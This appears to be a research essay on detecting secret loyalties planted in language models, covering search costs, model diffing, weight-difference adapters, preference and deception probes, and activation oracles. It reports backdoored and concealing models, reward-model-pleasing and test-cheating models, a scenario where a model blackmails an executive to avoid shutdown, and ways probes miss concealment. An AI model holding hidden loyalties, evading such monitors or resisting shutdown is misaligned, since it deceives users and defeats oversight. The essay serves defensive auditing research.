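The claim that principals can be listed is fairly convincing for the attacks that most worry Kwon and Banerjee, in which a state or an AI company's leadership uses its own access for its own benefit. It is much less convincing for hired insiders and companies with hidden owners. Kwon recommends ordering the candidates by how dangerous a loyalty to them would be, which is good advice when the budget is limited, even if the least dangerous candidates are missing from the list.

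### What a search costs

Names are only half of the search, because the scenario also has to meet the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger describe the task as a sweep over every combination of principal and condition. With 200 candidates, 50 guesses at the condition and 20 runs for each combination, the auditor needs

*200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 runs*

and a reference model doubles the number. Each run can be a long conversation that another model conducts and a third one scores. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of guesses, and suggest dropping conditions that closely resemble one another.

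Twenty runs may also be too few. Petri elicited the loyal behaviour from one of the diluted models in 3 of 100 conversations across the five levels. If the behaviour appears in 3% of runs for the correct combination, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 is

*1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%*

so an auditor who had guessed both the principal and the condition correctly would still miss the loyalty more than half the time. A 95% chance takes 99 runs per combination, or 990,000 in total.

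That calculation assumes that one sighting is enough, which is true only if clean models never behave this way. In the swap test on the 7B model, the fixed techniques seemed to reveal a loyalty to the wrong politician in 4–8% of answers. If innocent combinations produce loyal-looking behaviour in 5% of runs, nearly two-thirds of them will do so at least once in 20 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 combinations below 1%, the auditor has to ignore combinations with fewer than nine loyal-looking runs out of 20. The correct combination would almost always reach that threshold if its true rate were 70%, but at 18%, the figure for Macron, it would do so in about one audit in 200.

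Searching in two rounds raises the chance of finding the loyalty from 0.5% to almost 50%, with 16% more runs. In the first round, the auditor keeps every combination with at least four runs that look loyal. About 160 combinations with no real loyalty pass by chance, and a combination with a true rate of 18% passes half the time. In the second round, the auditor runs each remaining combination 200 more times, which takes about 32,000 runs and is nearly certain to distinguish a rate of 18% from one of 5%.

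Other ways to shorten the test depend on how the loyalty works. If it shows in a single decision and the auditor can read the model's token probabilities, one pass through the model gives a score without any sampling. All 10,000 combinations then take 20,000 passes, including those for the reference model. This won't help with a loyalty like the one to Macron, which shows over several turns of conversation. The auditor could also test people in groups, for example with a decision that benefits ten candidates, and split up only the groups that the model favours. That cuts the first round from 200,000 runs to 20,000, but a selective loyalty might not show when its principal is one of ten. Nobody seems to have tried group testing on a loyal model.

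### Standing in for people who are not on the list

The auditor can include candidates without knowing who they are. The prompt can give a candidate a placeholder name, such as "Person X" or an invented surname, and describe their post and interests. It can also leave out the name and refer to the candidate only by their post, such as "the deputy director of the regional procurement office". Whether either method works probably depends on what the training tied the loyalty to. This is an inference, since no published test has compared the two on a loyal model.

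| What the loyalty is tied to | Prompt with the name "Anna Schmidt" only | Placeholder name with her post |
|---|---|---|
| Her exact name | Should reveal it | Should miss it |
| Her post | Reveals it only if the model knows that she holds the post | Should reveal it |
| Procurement officials in general | Reveals it only if the model knows her job | Should reveal it |
| Her brother's firm | Should miss it | Reveals it only if the prompt names the firm |
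| The codeword "Larkspur" | Reveals it only if her name leads the model to the codeword | Should miss it, unless the model has also linked the codeword to her post |

Placeholders can also serve as comparisons, and this use doesn't depend on luck. An invented person with Schmidt's post and interests is a good comparison for Schmidt because the two differ only in name. If the model favours them equally, her name has no special status, though her post still might.

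Role labels take little work to add. A few hundred descriptions, such as "the developer's chief executive" or "the owner of the winning bidder", would cover many people whom no auditor could name in advance, including people who take up their posts after the audit. They can also detect loyalty to some shell companies, if the loyalty depends on who the hidden owner is and the prompt identifies that owner. They can't detect loyalty to Halden Freight if the model has learned only the company's name.

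A loyalty tied to one exact name is therefore the hardest for these substitutes to detect. Placeholders and role labels won't trigger it, and neither will the names of similar people if the attacker trained the model to refuse them. Even the right person's name may not trigger it if the form is wrong. The attacker's text might always have said "A. M. Schmidt", so the auditor would have to check whether the model also responds to "Anna Schmidt". This secrecy makes the loyalty less useful to the attacker, because a model that responds to only one form of the name will do nothing for Schmidt when a document calls her "the deputy director".

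Against such a loyalty, the auditor's best remaining option may be a very long list. Inserting a name in a template takes no thought, so an auditor who can use single-pass scores could take a million names from company registers and staff directories and try each in ten decisions. At 500 tokens per decision, this would take 5 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a developer uses for training. False alarms are again the difficulty. Under the assumptions of the earlier toy calculation, a million names require a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations, which a signal of 3 standard deviations would exceed only 0.5% of the time, so the auditor would have to retest the highest scorers in new decisions. The list would also have to contain the principal's name. It would include Anna Schmidt and might include Halden Freight, but not "Larkspur" in the sense the attacker gave it.

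## Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

An auditor who compares two versions of a model, which researchers call *model diffing*, doesn't need to have thought of Anna Schmidt, Halden Freight or "Larkspur" beforehand. If an attacker made the model loyal during its last round of training, the version from before that round doesn't have the loyalty, so the loyalty is one of the differences between the two. The auditor runs both versions on the same text, or subtracts one set of weights from the other, and tries to interpret the result.

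An auditor can easily show that a model has changed, but that alone is nearly useless for identifying a hidden principal. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models to stay close to the original on ordinary conversations, and the 7B model's predictions there differ from the original's by an average of only 0.0043 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). But over 1,600 tokens these differences add up to about 6.9 nats, enough to tell the two models apart at odds of 1,000 to 1. Harmless fine-tuning also leaves detectable differences, which was the difficulty with LoyalLens. The auditor needs the comparison to reveal the principal's name, or at least a topic narrow enough to suggest where to look.

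### Why an obscure name might stand out

A comparison measures change, so fame could make a principal harder to notice. Suppose that training leads a model to bring up its principal in one more answer per million. If it already mentioned Macron in 10 answers per million, it now mentions him in 11, and the logarithm of the rate rises by

*log(11/10) ≈ 0.1*

If it used to mention Anna Schmidt in one answer per billion, the same addition gives

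*log(1.001/0.001) ≈ 6.9*

Ranking names by the ratio between the two versions would put Schmidt far above Macron, while ranking them by the absolute difference would score them equally. The model's activations might show a similar contrast, because training can attach a loyalty to what the model already knows about Macron, but has to add most of what the model knows about Schmidt.

This is only a hypothesis, since no published comparison of model versions seems to have varied how well known a party is. It may be wrong because most of the available tools rank single tokens, and "Anna" and the pieces of "Schmidt" are common even though the full name is rare. Ratios for rare names also fluctuate a lot by chance, so ranking by ratio could put many other obscure names above Schmidt.

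### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

The best-studied method is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues developed to find the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. They run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they subtract the activations in a middle layer and average the results:

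*δ̄ⱼ = average over texts x of [h_tuned,ⱼ(x) − h_original,ⱼ(x)]*

The averaging removes any change that depends on the text and keeps what the fine-tuning added to every text. If the loyal model represents Schmidt only when a document mentions her, her representation will be missing from *δ̄ⱼ*, but a weak representation of her that is present whatever the text should remain.

Minder and colleagues then interpret the difference in three ways. They apply the logit lens to it. They use *Patchscope*, which inserts a scaled copy of the difference into a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, so that the model tends to write the word the difference most resembles. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered this way, a model that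 had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone responded with "cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. For each model, an agent running on GPT-5 received the results of all three techniques, could send a few prompts to both versions, and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5.

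| Agent | Broad objective found (grade 2 or higher) | Most details found (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs about baking, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic of baking, while higher grades required specific false claims, such as the wrong oven temperature. On this scale, the method found the topic about three times as often as it found most of the details. By analogy, an audit of a model loyal to Schmidt would be more likely to find "procurement" than her name. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 33 models favoured a person or organization.

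Steering has an advantage over the two single-token techniques when the principal is obscure, because a steered model writes whole sentences and could complete the name. *Natural language autoencoders* might also produce the full name. They translate an activation into text and are judged by how well the activation can be rebuilt from that text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to activation differences in models that hide a word. It scores separately whether the text contains the secret word and whether it only contains words such as "hint" or "secret". A test on loyal models should likewise score naming Schmidt separately from detecting that the model is concealing something.

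The logit lens has another weakness, which may explain why it failed to reveal Tokyo in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. It treats a middle-layer direction as if the last layer had produced it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, first multiplies the difference by a matrix *J* that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final activation:

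*δ_final ≈ J·δ_middle*

This translates the direction into its effect on the output. The result is still a ranking of single tokens.

### How much ordinary data weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected that their models had overfitted to a concept common to every training example. To test this, they ran both versions on the fine-tuning text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along *δ̄* with the original model's. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning text less accurately. Two of them predicted ordinary web text more accurately, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had been applying the concept to unrelated text.

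The method's findings in a loyal model may therefore depend on what the training examples had in common. If every example mentioned Schmidt, the shared concept could be Schmidt. Lamerton and Roger's data includes refusals about other politicians, so the concept its examples share is closer to political extremism than to Macron. Activation differencing might therefore reveal the subject of the loyalty without revealing the beneficiary.

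The trace also fades when training includes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. A tenth as much ordinary text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. The models also tended to believe the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model.

A loyalty can survive much more dilution than that. Lamerton and Roger trained models on 7, 15 or 31 ordinary conversations for every loyal example, and the models still showed the loyalty in 55.5–64.5% of the conversations where they were supposed to. The comparison is imperfect, since those models saw the loyal examples many times and the added text was chat. But it gives some reason to expect that activation differencing would do poorly on these models, though nobody seems to have tried it.

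*Diff Mining* (2026) offers a more robust alternative, which compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next tokens instead of their internal activations. It found significantly more relevant tokens than activation differencing did, with anything from no added pretraining text to twice as much as the fine-tuning text, and an agent that used its results also did better. The method might favour obscure names, because a difference in these scores is essentially a log-ratio of probabilities. However, its output is again a list of tokens, and the highest ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning text in the comparison was two to one, well below seven to one.

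Mixing doesn't always hide the trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient" could still reveal that a model had been trained on documents about baking, and that adding chat data made its activations look *less* natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave a language model descriptions of activation differences, written by activation oracles, and asked it to identify the behaviour that researchers had planted. How well it did also depended strongly on how they had trained the test model. An auditor who measures recall on one kind of loyal model therefore has little basis for predicting recall on another, even if both serve Schmidt.

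Real post-training is far broader than any of these experiments. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and only a partial one when the fine-tuning covered a wider specialist field. This could help an auditor, because broad legitimate training might not hide the trace of a narrow loyalty. But if an attacker spreads examples that teach the loyalty throughout that broad training, the loyalty may leave as little trace as the rest of the training does.

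### Training one dictionary on both versions

An average difference can blur several changes together. A *crosscoder* tries to separate them by training one sparse dictionary on the activations of both versions. Let *x₁* be the original model's activation and *x₂* the suspect model's activation on the same text. The crosscoder encodes both, averages the results and keeps only the largest coefficients, *z*. It then rebuilds each activation with that version's own set of directions:

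*x₁ ≈ D₁z and x₂ ≈ D₂z*

Each feature now has two directions, *d₁* and *d₂*, and their lengths indicate which version uses it:

*R = |d₁|/(|d₁| + |d₂|)*

An *R* near 0.5 means both versions use the feature, while an *R* near 0 means the feature is largely new in the suspect model. An auditor can sort the dictionary by *R* and read only the new features, without needing a list of names.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, and a feature that matters on very few tokens adds little to that accuracy. So common features take up the limited number of active slots. Ordinary SAEs miss rare names for much the same reason.

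Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the versions and add a second training target:

*error = |(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z_new|²*

Here *z_new* contains only the reserved features. A feature is now included if it helps explain what changed, even if its subject rarely comes up. To amplify small changes, the researchers also have each version answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both versions on all 200,000 answers.

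The experiments used ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and a dictionary of at most about 20,000 features. In every model, the method found features that affected the planted behaviour when used for steering. It beat earlier SAE-based approaches and roughly matched activation differencing. The results were qualitatively the same without the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would usually not have.

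The features are easiest to interpret as topics. One feature from a model with false beliefs about abortion politics in Kansas was most active on words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "majority". A crosscoder can therefore point to a specific place, but the model already knew Kansas well. A feature's label also depends on which text the auditor has. If the loyalty to Schmidt showed in one of every 10,000 general answers, only ten of the suspect model's 100,000 answers would reflect it, and the other training text might never mention her. The auditor would then probably see a feature for officials or public contracts and have to infer the connection to Schmidt.

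It may be simpler to have a language model compare the two versions' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as one based on SAEs. It typically described differences in more abstract terms, which could help in recognizing favouritism but less in identifying whom it benefits. Because it uses only the answers, it also depends entirely on having prompts that evoke the loyalty.

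### Reading the change in the weights

A comparison of weights doesn't depend on which prompts the auditor tries, because the weights contain a dormant loyalty as well as an active one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference between two versions of a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

*W₂ − W₁ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each part reads one direction *v* from its input and writes one direction *u* to its output, with strength *σ*. The strongest parts corresponded to newly learned behaviours. Zhong and Raghunathan checked whether activations pointed along these directions, which let them detect with high precision text that evoked such behaviours.

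They also applied the method to publicly released chat models, whose post-training was real and broad. They found that developers had focused on mathematics, emoji and, in one case, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Comparing weights can therefore lead an auditor to a particular company's product. But Midjourney is famous. The method flags text rather than supplying a name, so an auditor would find Schmidt only if some of the flagged text mentioned her.

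Other researchers train a model to describe in words how it has changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each was trained to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the user's message began with a certain three-digit code. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model answer when asked which topic it was trained on.

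For one Qwen model, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on 100 versions not used in this training. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and inferring the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well with a type of trigger that was not in its training. It succeeded without being given the trigger, and an auditor looking for a password-protected loyalty would also have to work without the password.

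A second adapter, trained to report three-digit codes, failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models in the study. Goel and colleagues suggest that reconstructing a trigger may be inherently harder than describing a behaviour, since a model can recognise a matching input without being able to produce one. An obscure name resembles such a code because no one could guess it from anything else the model has learned.

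Whether the comparison with a code holds may depend on where Schmidt's name appeared during training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar adapter on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests in a secret cipher. The adapter often reported that the models would comply but didn't name the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had occurred only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to write. If Schmidt's name likewise appeared only in the requests, an adapter might report favouritism in procurement without naming her. It would be more likely to name her if the loyal answers praised her by name.

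Goel and colleagues' adapters did not transfer between tasks. They trained one on sets of news stories, each expanding a single invented headline, and it recovered the gist of new headlines well. But when they applied the adapter for topics to headlines, or the reverse, it did little better than asking the model directly. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on hundreds of models with many kinds of behaviour. On the AuditBench models, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. They report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' own results include a black-box tool at 58%, so the lead over black-box methods may be slight.

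Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. It never said that the habits were meant to please reward models. A loyal model could likewise list odd preferences about tenders and building firms without mentioning Schmidt. The adapter also tends to make models falsely report behaviours like those in its training data, so an auditor would have to check each preference.

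The closest test of unfamiliar facts is in *Imprint Reader* by Chen, Lin and Shao (2026). They collected facts that Qwen3-14B couldn't give before a small update to its weights but could give afterwards. They then trained a copy of the model, the Reader, to describe an update added to its own weights when asked a question that didn't hint at the update's content. They included some empty or random updates to teach the Reader to indicate when there was nothing to report.

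The Reader made 100 attempts to describe each new update. At least one attempt was correct for 2% of the updates that taught facts and 16% of those that taught behaviours. This gap suggests that an auditor would discover that a model favours someone more often than they would identify the person, though the updates did not involve loyalties. Goel and colleagues' adapters scored far better on a narrower task, in which most topics were familiar words or phrases.

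The Reader may be more useful for checking names than for producing them. It gave the correct description a log-probability 0.1255 nats per token higher with the matching update than with another update of the same type. Over a 20-token description, that adds up to 2.5 nats, which makes the description about 12 times more probable. An auditor could write "the model favours Anna Schmidt" and compare its probability under the suspect update and under harmless ones. The auditor would again need a list of candidate names, but testing even a very long list would take little compute. The 0.1255 figure is an average, so the signal for a single obscure name might be much weaker.

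All of these methods learned from changes that researchers had planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and trained an adapter to describe how each had changed in 13 safety categories. The adapter also worked on unseen models and categories. But its output covers only whether a model became safer or riskier in an area such as violence or cyberattacks, so it cannot name who benefits from the change.

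### When no clean earlier version exists

Every direct comparison assumes that the reference model lacks the loyalty. Roughly speaking, what the auditor observes is

*difference = legitimate changes + loyalty in the suspect model − loyalty in the reference model*

If the attacker tampered with the pretraining data and the auditor compares the finished assistant with the pretrained model, the last two terms may cancel. The auditor would then find no sign of the loyalty, whether the principal was Schmidt or Macron.

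Shenoy and colleagues measured how much this matters for their adapters, using two AuditBench behaviours. One was the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, where the principal is again well known. When the model acquired the behaviour after they had built the adapter, it described the behaviour in 22–26% of its answers. The rate fell to 8–10% when they built the adapter from a model that already had the behaviour, and it was 0% without any adapter. An adapter can therefore reveal something that a subtraction would cancel, perhaps because it teaches models to report on their behaviour in general.

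Comparing a model with a much earlier version can help if the loyalty was added late. Minder and colleagues tried this with five false facts, each taught to two models. They compared the ten fine-tuned versions with the original pretrained models instead of the chat versions from just before the fine-tuning, so the difference also included all of chat training. The trace of the fine-tuning was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. An auditor who doesn't know when somebody tampered with a model could therefore choose an early version for the comparison. However, the experiment used narrow fine-tuning that came last, and a loyalty followed by more training could be harder to detect.

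If even the pretrained model is suspect, another developer's model could serve as the reference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to unrelated models, such as a Llama and a Qwen model, by training them on 100 million pairs of activations for matching tokens. Kassem and colleagues say the approach suits large, stable differences between models. A loyalty to a deputy director would be a small difference, and the two developers' models would also differ in how much they had learned about her.

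A developer can also save copies of the model during pretraining and compare each with the next. An obscure name that suddenly gained importance might stand out if the attacker's documents all appeared between two consecutive copies. If they were spread evenly, the change between any two consecutive copies would be small, and the only copies without the loyalty would be those saved before the model had learned much. The developer would then have to look for the loyalty in the pretraining text, as Lamerton and Roger did with a monitor on much smaller fine-tuning sets.

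## Reading favouritism and concealment without naming the principal

Comparing two versions of a model tends to reveal what a loyalty concerns before it reveals who benefits, and it requires a version that nobody has tampered with. An auditor can also look for favouritism or concealment before trying to identify the beneficiary. When a model loyal to the deputy director steers a contract to her brother's firm, it may represent, without reference to her name, that one outcome is preferable because it helps somebody and that a fact is being withheld from the user. If an auditor could detect either of these, it would not matter whether the model knew the principal as Anna Schmidt, as "Larkspur" or as whoever holds her post.

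Reading favouritism and concealment without naming the principal can work only if the model encodes its relation to the principal in much the same way whoever the principal is. Otherwise, a detector built from models loyal to Russia would miss a loyalty to Schmidt. The relation must also be active during the audit and differ from ordinary service to a user or operator. A model that helps a user's company bid for a contract prefers an outcome because it helps somebody, and one that keeps an operator's price list confidential is withholding a fact, but neither has a hidden loyalty.

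LoyalLens's probe directions did not transfer between principals, which is evidence against a shared encoding, though only weak evidence. Suppose that loyalty to principal *n* shifts a model's activations by

*δₙ = a·r + uₙ*

where *r* is a direction of length 1 that all loyalties share and *uₙ* is specific to one principal and training run. If *a* is 1 and every *uₙ* has length 3 and is perpendicular to the rest, the shifts for two principals have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, so a probe trained on one would hardly work on the other. But the average shift over *k* principals has a similarity to *r* of

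*1/√(1 + 9/k)*

which is 0.32 for one principal, 0.71 for nine and 0.96 for 100. An auditor could therefore train many model organisms with different fictional principals, subtract a matched control from each and average the results. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so *a* could be small or zero.

### Preferences that personas share

The best evidence for a shared encoding of preference comes from work on personas, the characters a model can adopt, including its default helpful assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested whether a model represents different personas' preferences along the same internal direction in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones, and recorded which task it chose. They calculated a utility for each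 task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

The predictions correlated with the measured utilities of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the researchers left a task's whole topic out of the training data. The vector also affects choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

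The researchers then prompted the model to adopt other personas and applied the same probe. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's choices equally badly, but its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with them. They also trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked for every persona they tried.

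In a related test, the probe scored prewritten answers to harmful and harmless requests. It scored the harmless answers 4.52 points higher under the assistant persona, but the harmful ones 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents only the content of the conversation, still scored the harmless answers higher under the evil persona. The preference vector therefore seems to track what the current persona favours, not just the text's content.

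If so, the probe might also respond to whatever a hidden loyalty favours. The closest test used prompts such as "you hate cheese", followed by a task that involved the subject only incidentally, such as a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. A prompt saying that the model adored Halden Freight would create a crude loyalty, visible to anyone who read the prompt.

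A secret loyalty comes from training, though, and the evidence on trained personas is mixed. Gilg and colleagues found some transfer between versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different trained characters. But transfer was essentially zero in both directions between the ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist, and steering didn't work on the Qwen model either. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate, which would be bad for auditors because the models that matter most are large. Even in Gemma, the correlation of 0.24 for the evil persona means the probe accounted for only about 6% of the variation in that persona's preferences.

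The vector also measures how much a model prefers something, not why, and a model may prefer a bid because it is cheaper. To isolate favouritism, an auditor could keep the bids identical and add one fact, that the official's brother owns one of the firms. A clean model should treat this as a conflict of interest and, if anything, value that firm's bid less. A higher score for that bid would be suspicious whatever the official's name was. This design is untested, and the vector comes from choices about which task to do, not about who should win a contract.

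### Preferences that a model does not voice

An internal measure of preference is most useful if a model can have a preference that doesn't show in its answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, reports one such case. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which is the logit lens with a matrix *J* inserted to translate between layers, as in the work on activation differences. They averaged *J* over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions, so the highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

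In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option the model preferred less. Immediately after the choice, the word "BUT", in capitals, scored highly in the lens. The signal was much weaker when the prewritten answer chose the preferred option or stated a factual error. Yet in 88% of the cases where the prewritten choice went against the model's preference, the model went on to argue for that choice.

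An auditor could use the same method on a suspect model by writing answers that award a contract to each bidder in turn and checking which answers produce an internal objection. The auditor would need realistic tenders but not the principal's name. A clean model might also produce an objection, for example if the answer picks an overpriced bid, so the bids would have to be of equal quality.

The lens may also help if the model doesn't act on its loyalty because it recognizes a test. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. If a hidden loyalty is inactive for the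 same reason, suppressing these directions might activate it.

### Signs of concealment

Researchers have used linear probes to detect concealment since at least 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues caught sleeper agents with them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied them to strategic deception in 2025. Gilg and colleagues point to a weakness in such probes. Researchers train them on text from a particular set of personas, but a model might deceive people in deployment under a very different persona. The meaning of the preference vector changed with the persona, so the meaning of a deception direction might too.

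They also cite Haralambiev's 2026 article *Why safety probes catch liars but miss fanatics*. The distinction in the title matters for loyalty. If training has convinced a model that helping Schmidt is right, or has only given it a habit of preferring her brother's firm, the model can recommend the firm without representing the recommendation as deceptive. A deception probe would then have nothing to detect, though the preference might still be detectable.

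Features that are active during concealment can also respond to harmless habits of speech. In an informal comparison using a public replica of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, 43 SAE features were more active when the model hid its objective than when it admitted it. One of them often responded to polite openings such as "That's an excellent question". About half of the difference in that feature's activity was already present in the original model, which nobody had trained to hide anything.

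The Jacobian lens has produced clearer signals in models with known flaws. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks before safety training partly corrected it. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and forced its reply to begin with "I". Words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" often appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens, while a clean comparison model showed essentially none of them. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal in any version. A procurement loyalty might likewise produce no signal until the auditor asks about procurement.

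In the auditing-game model, which secretly tries to please reward models, the signal was less tied to context. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for recipes, questions about the model itself and even "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the clean comparison model, and the ordinary logit lens showed neither word. This is encouraging for detecting loyalty to an obscure principal, because the two words describe the hidden objective without naming anyone. In a loyal model, the equivalent might be "favour" or "corrupt". But the researchers already knew the objective when they chose which words to count. They also caution that sufficiently automatic behaviour might never involve the representations that the lens reads, a particular concern for habit-like loyalties such as those in LoyalLens.

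Finding no signal in comparison models doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that raises no alarms on 40 clean prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 7%. An innocent instruction can also cause an alarm. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "hiding" before a tool returned a wrong answer, because the operator's instructions described tool calls as private. It then showed "secret" when the model silently replaced the wrong answer with the right one.

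If a model rarely conceals anything, most alarms from a detector that monitors its ordinary traffic would be false. Suppose the detector catches 95% of concealment and raises a false alarm on 1% of other responses, and the model conceals something in one response out of 10,000. In a million responses, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 concealments and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Detecting the difference between this model's overall alarm rate and a clean model's would take roughly 20 million responses from each. If the auditor instead finds a task in which the model conceals something one time in ten, 200 responses would produce about 21 alarms, compared with two from the clean model. Choosing tasks that bring out the loyalty could therefore matter far more than small improvements to the detector.

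### Models that describe activations

Instead of training a separate probe for every relation, an auditor could put the question in words. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation *v* into the oracle at a placeholder token, whose own activation is *h*:

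*h_new = h + |h|·v/|v|*

The rescaling gives every inserted activation the same strength relative to *h*. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions in the prompt, such as what tone the assistant should use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives. All the activations come from the original model, so an audit is the first time the oracle receives activations from a fine-tuned model.

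Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built, using prompts that demand the secret. The oracle named the forbidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. An auditor could ask such an oracle whether the assistant is favouring anyone, or what it is leaving out. However, oracles did not help AuditBench's agent discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

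The oracles' answers are also unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes oracles that invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. It also discusses *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If a tender file mentions that the official's brother owns a bidder, an oracle might report a conflict of interest only because the file describes one. An auditor could check for this by asking the same question about a clean model that has read the same file.

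To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. All their changes together raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, and this one produced the largest single gain. They also found that some oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. That is still too low for a strict audit, because if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would catch only about 16% of sycophantic answers.

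A direct question can also prompt an oracle to guess. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this because they describe activations without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description. They first train both copies on summaries of text, because otherwise the descriptions can turn into gibberish.

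The researchers applied the method to the auditing-game model. In a typical successful run, an AI agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included unrequested chocolate, and found descriptions of this as an instance of known reward-model biases. Agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, while SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. An auditor who read the wrong layer of a loyal model might therefore learn that it favours certain building firms without learning that it does so for somebody's sake.

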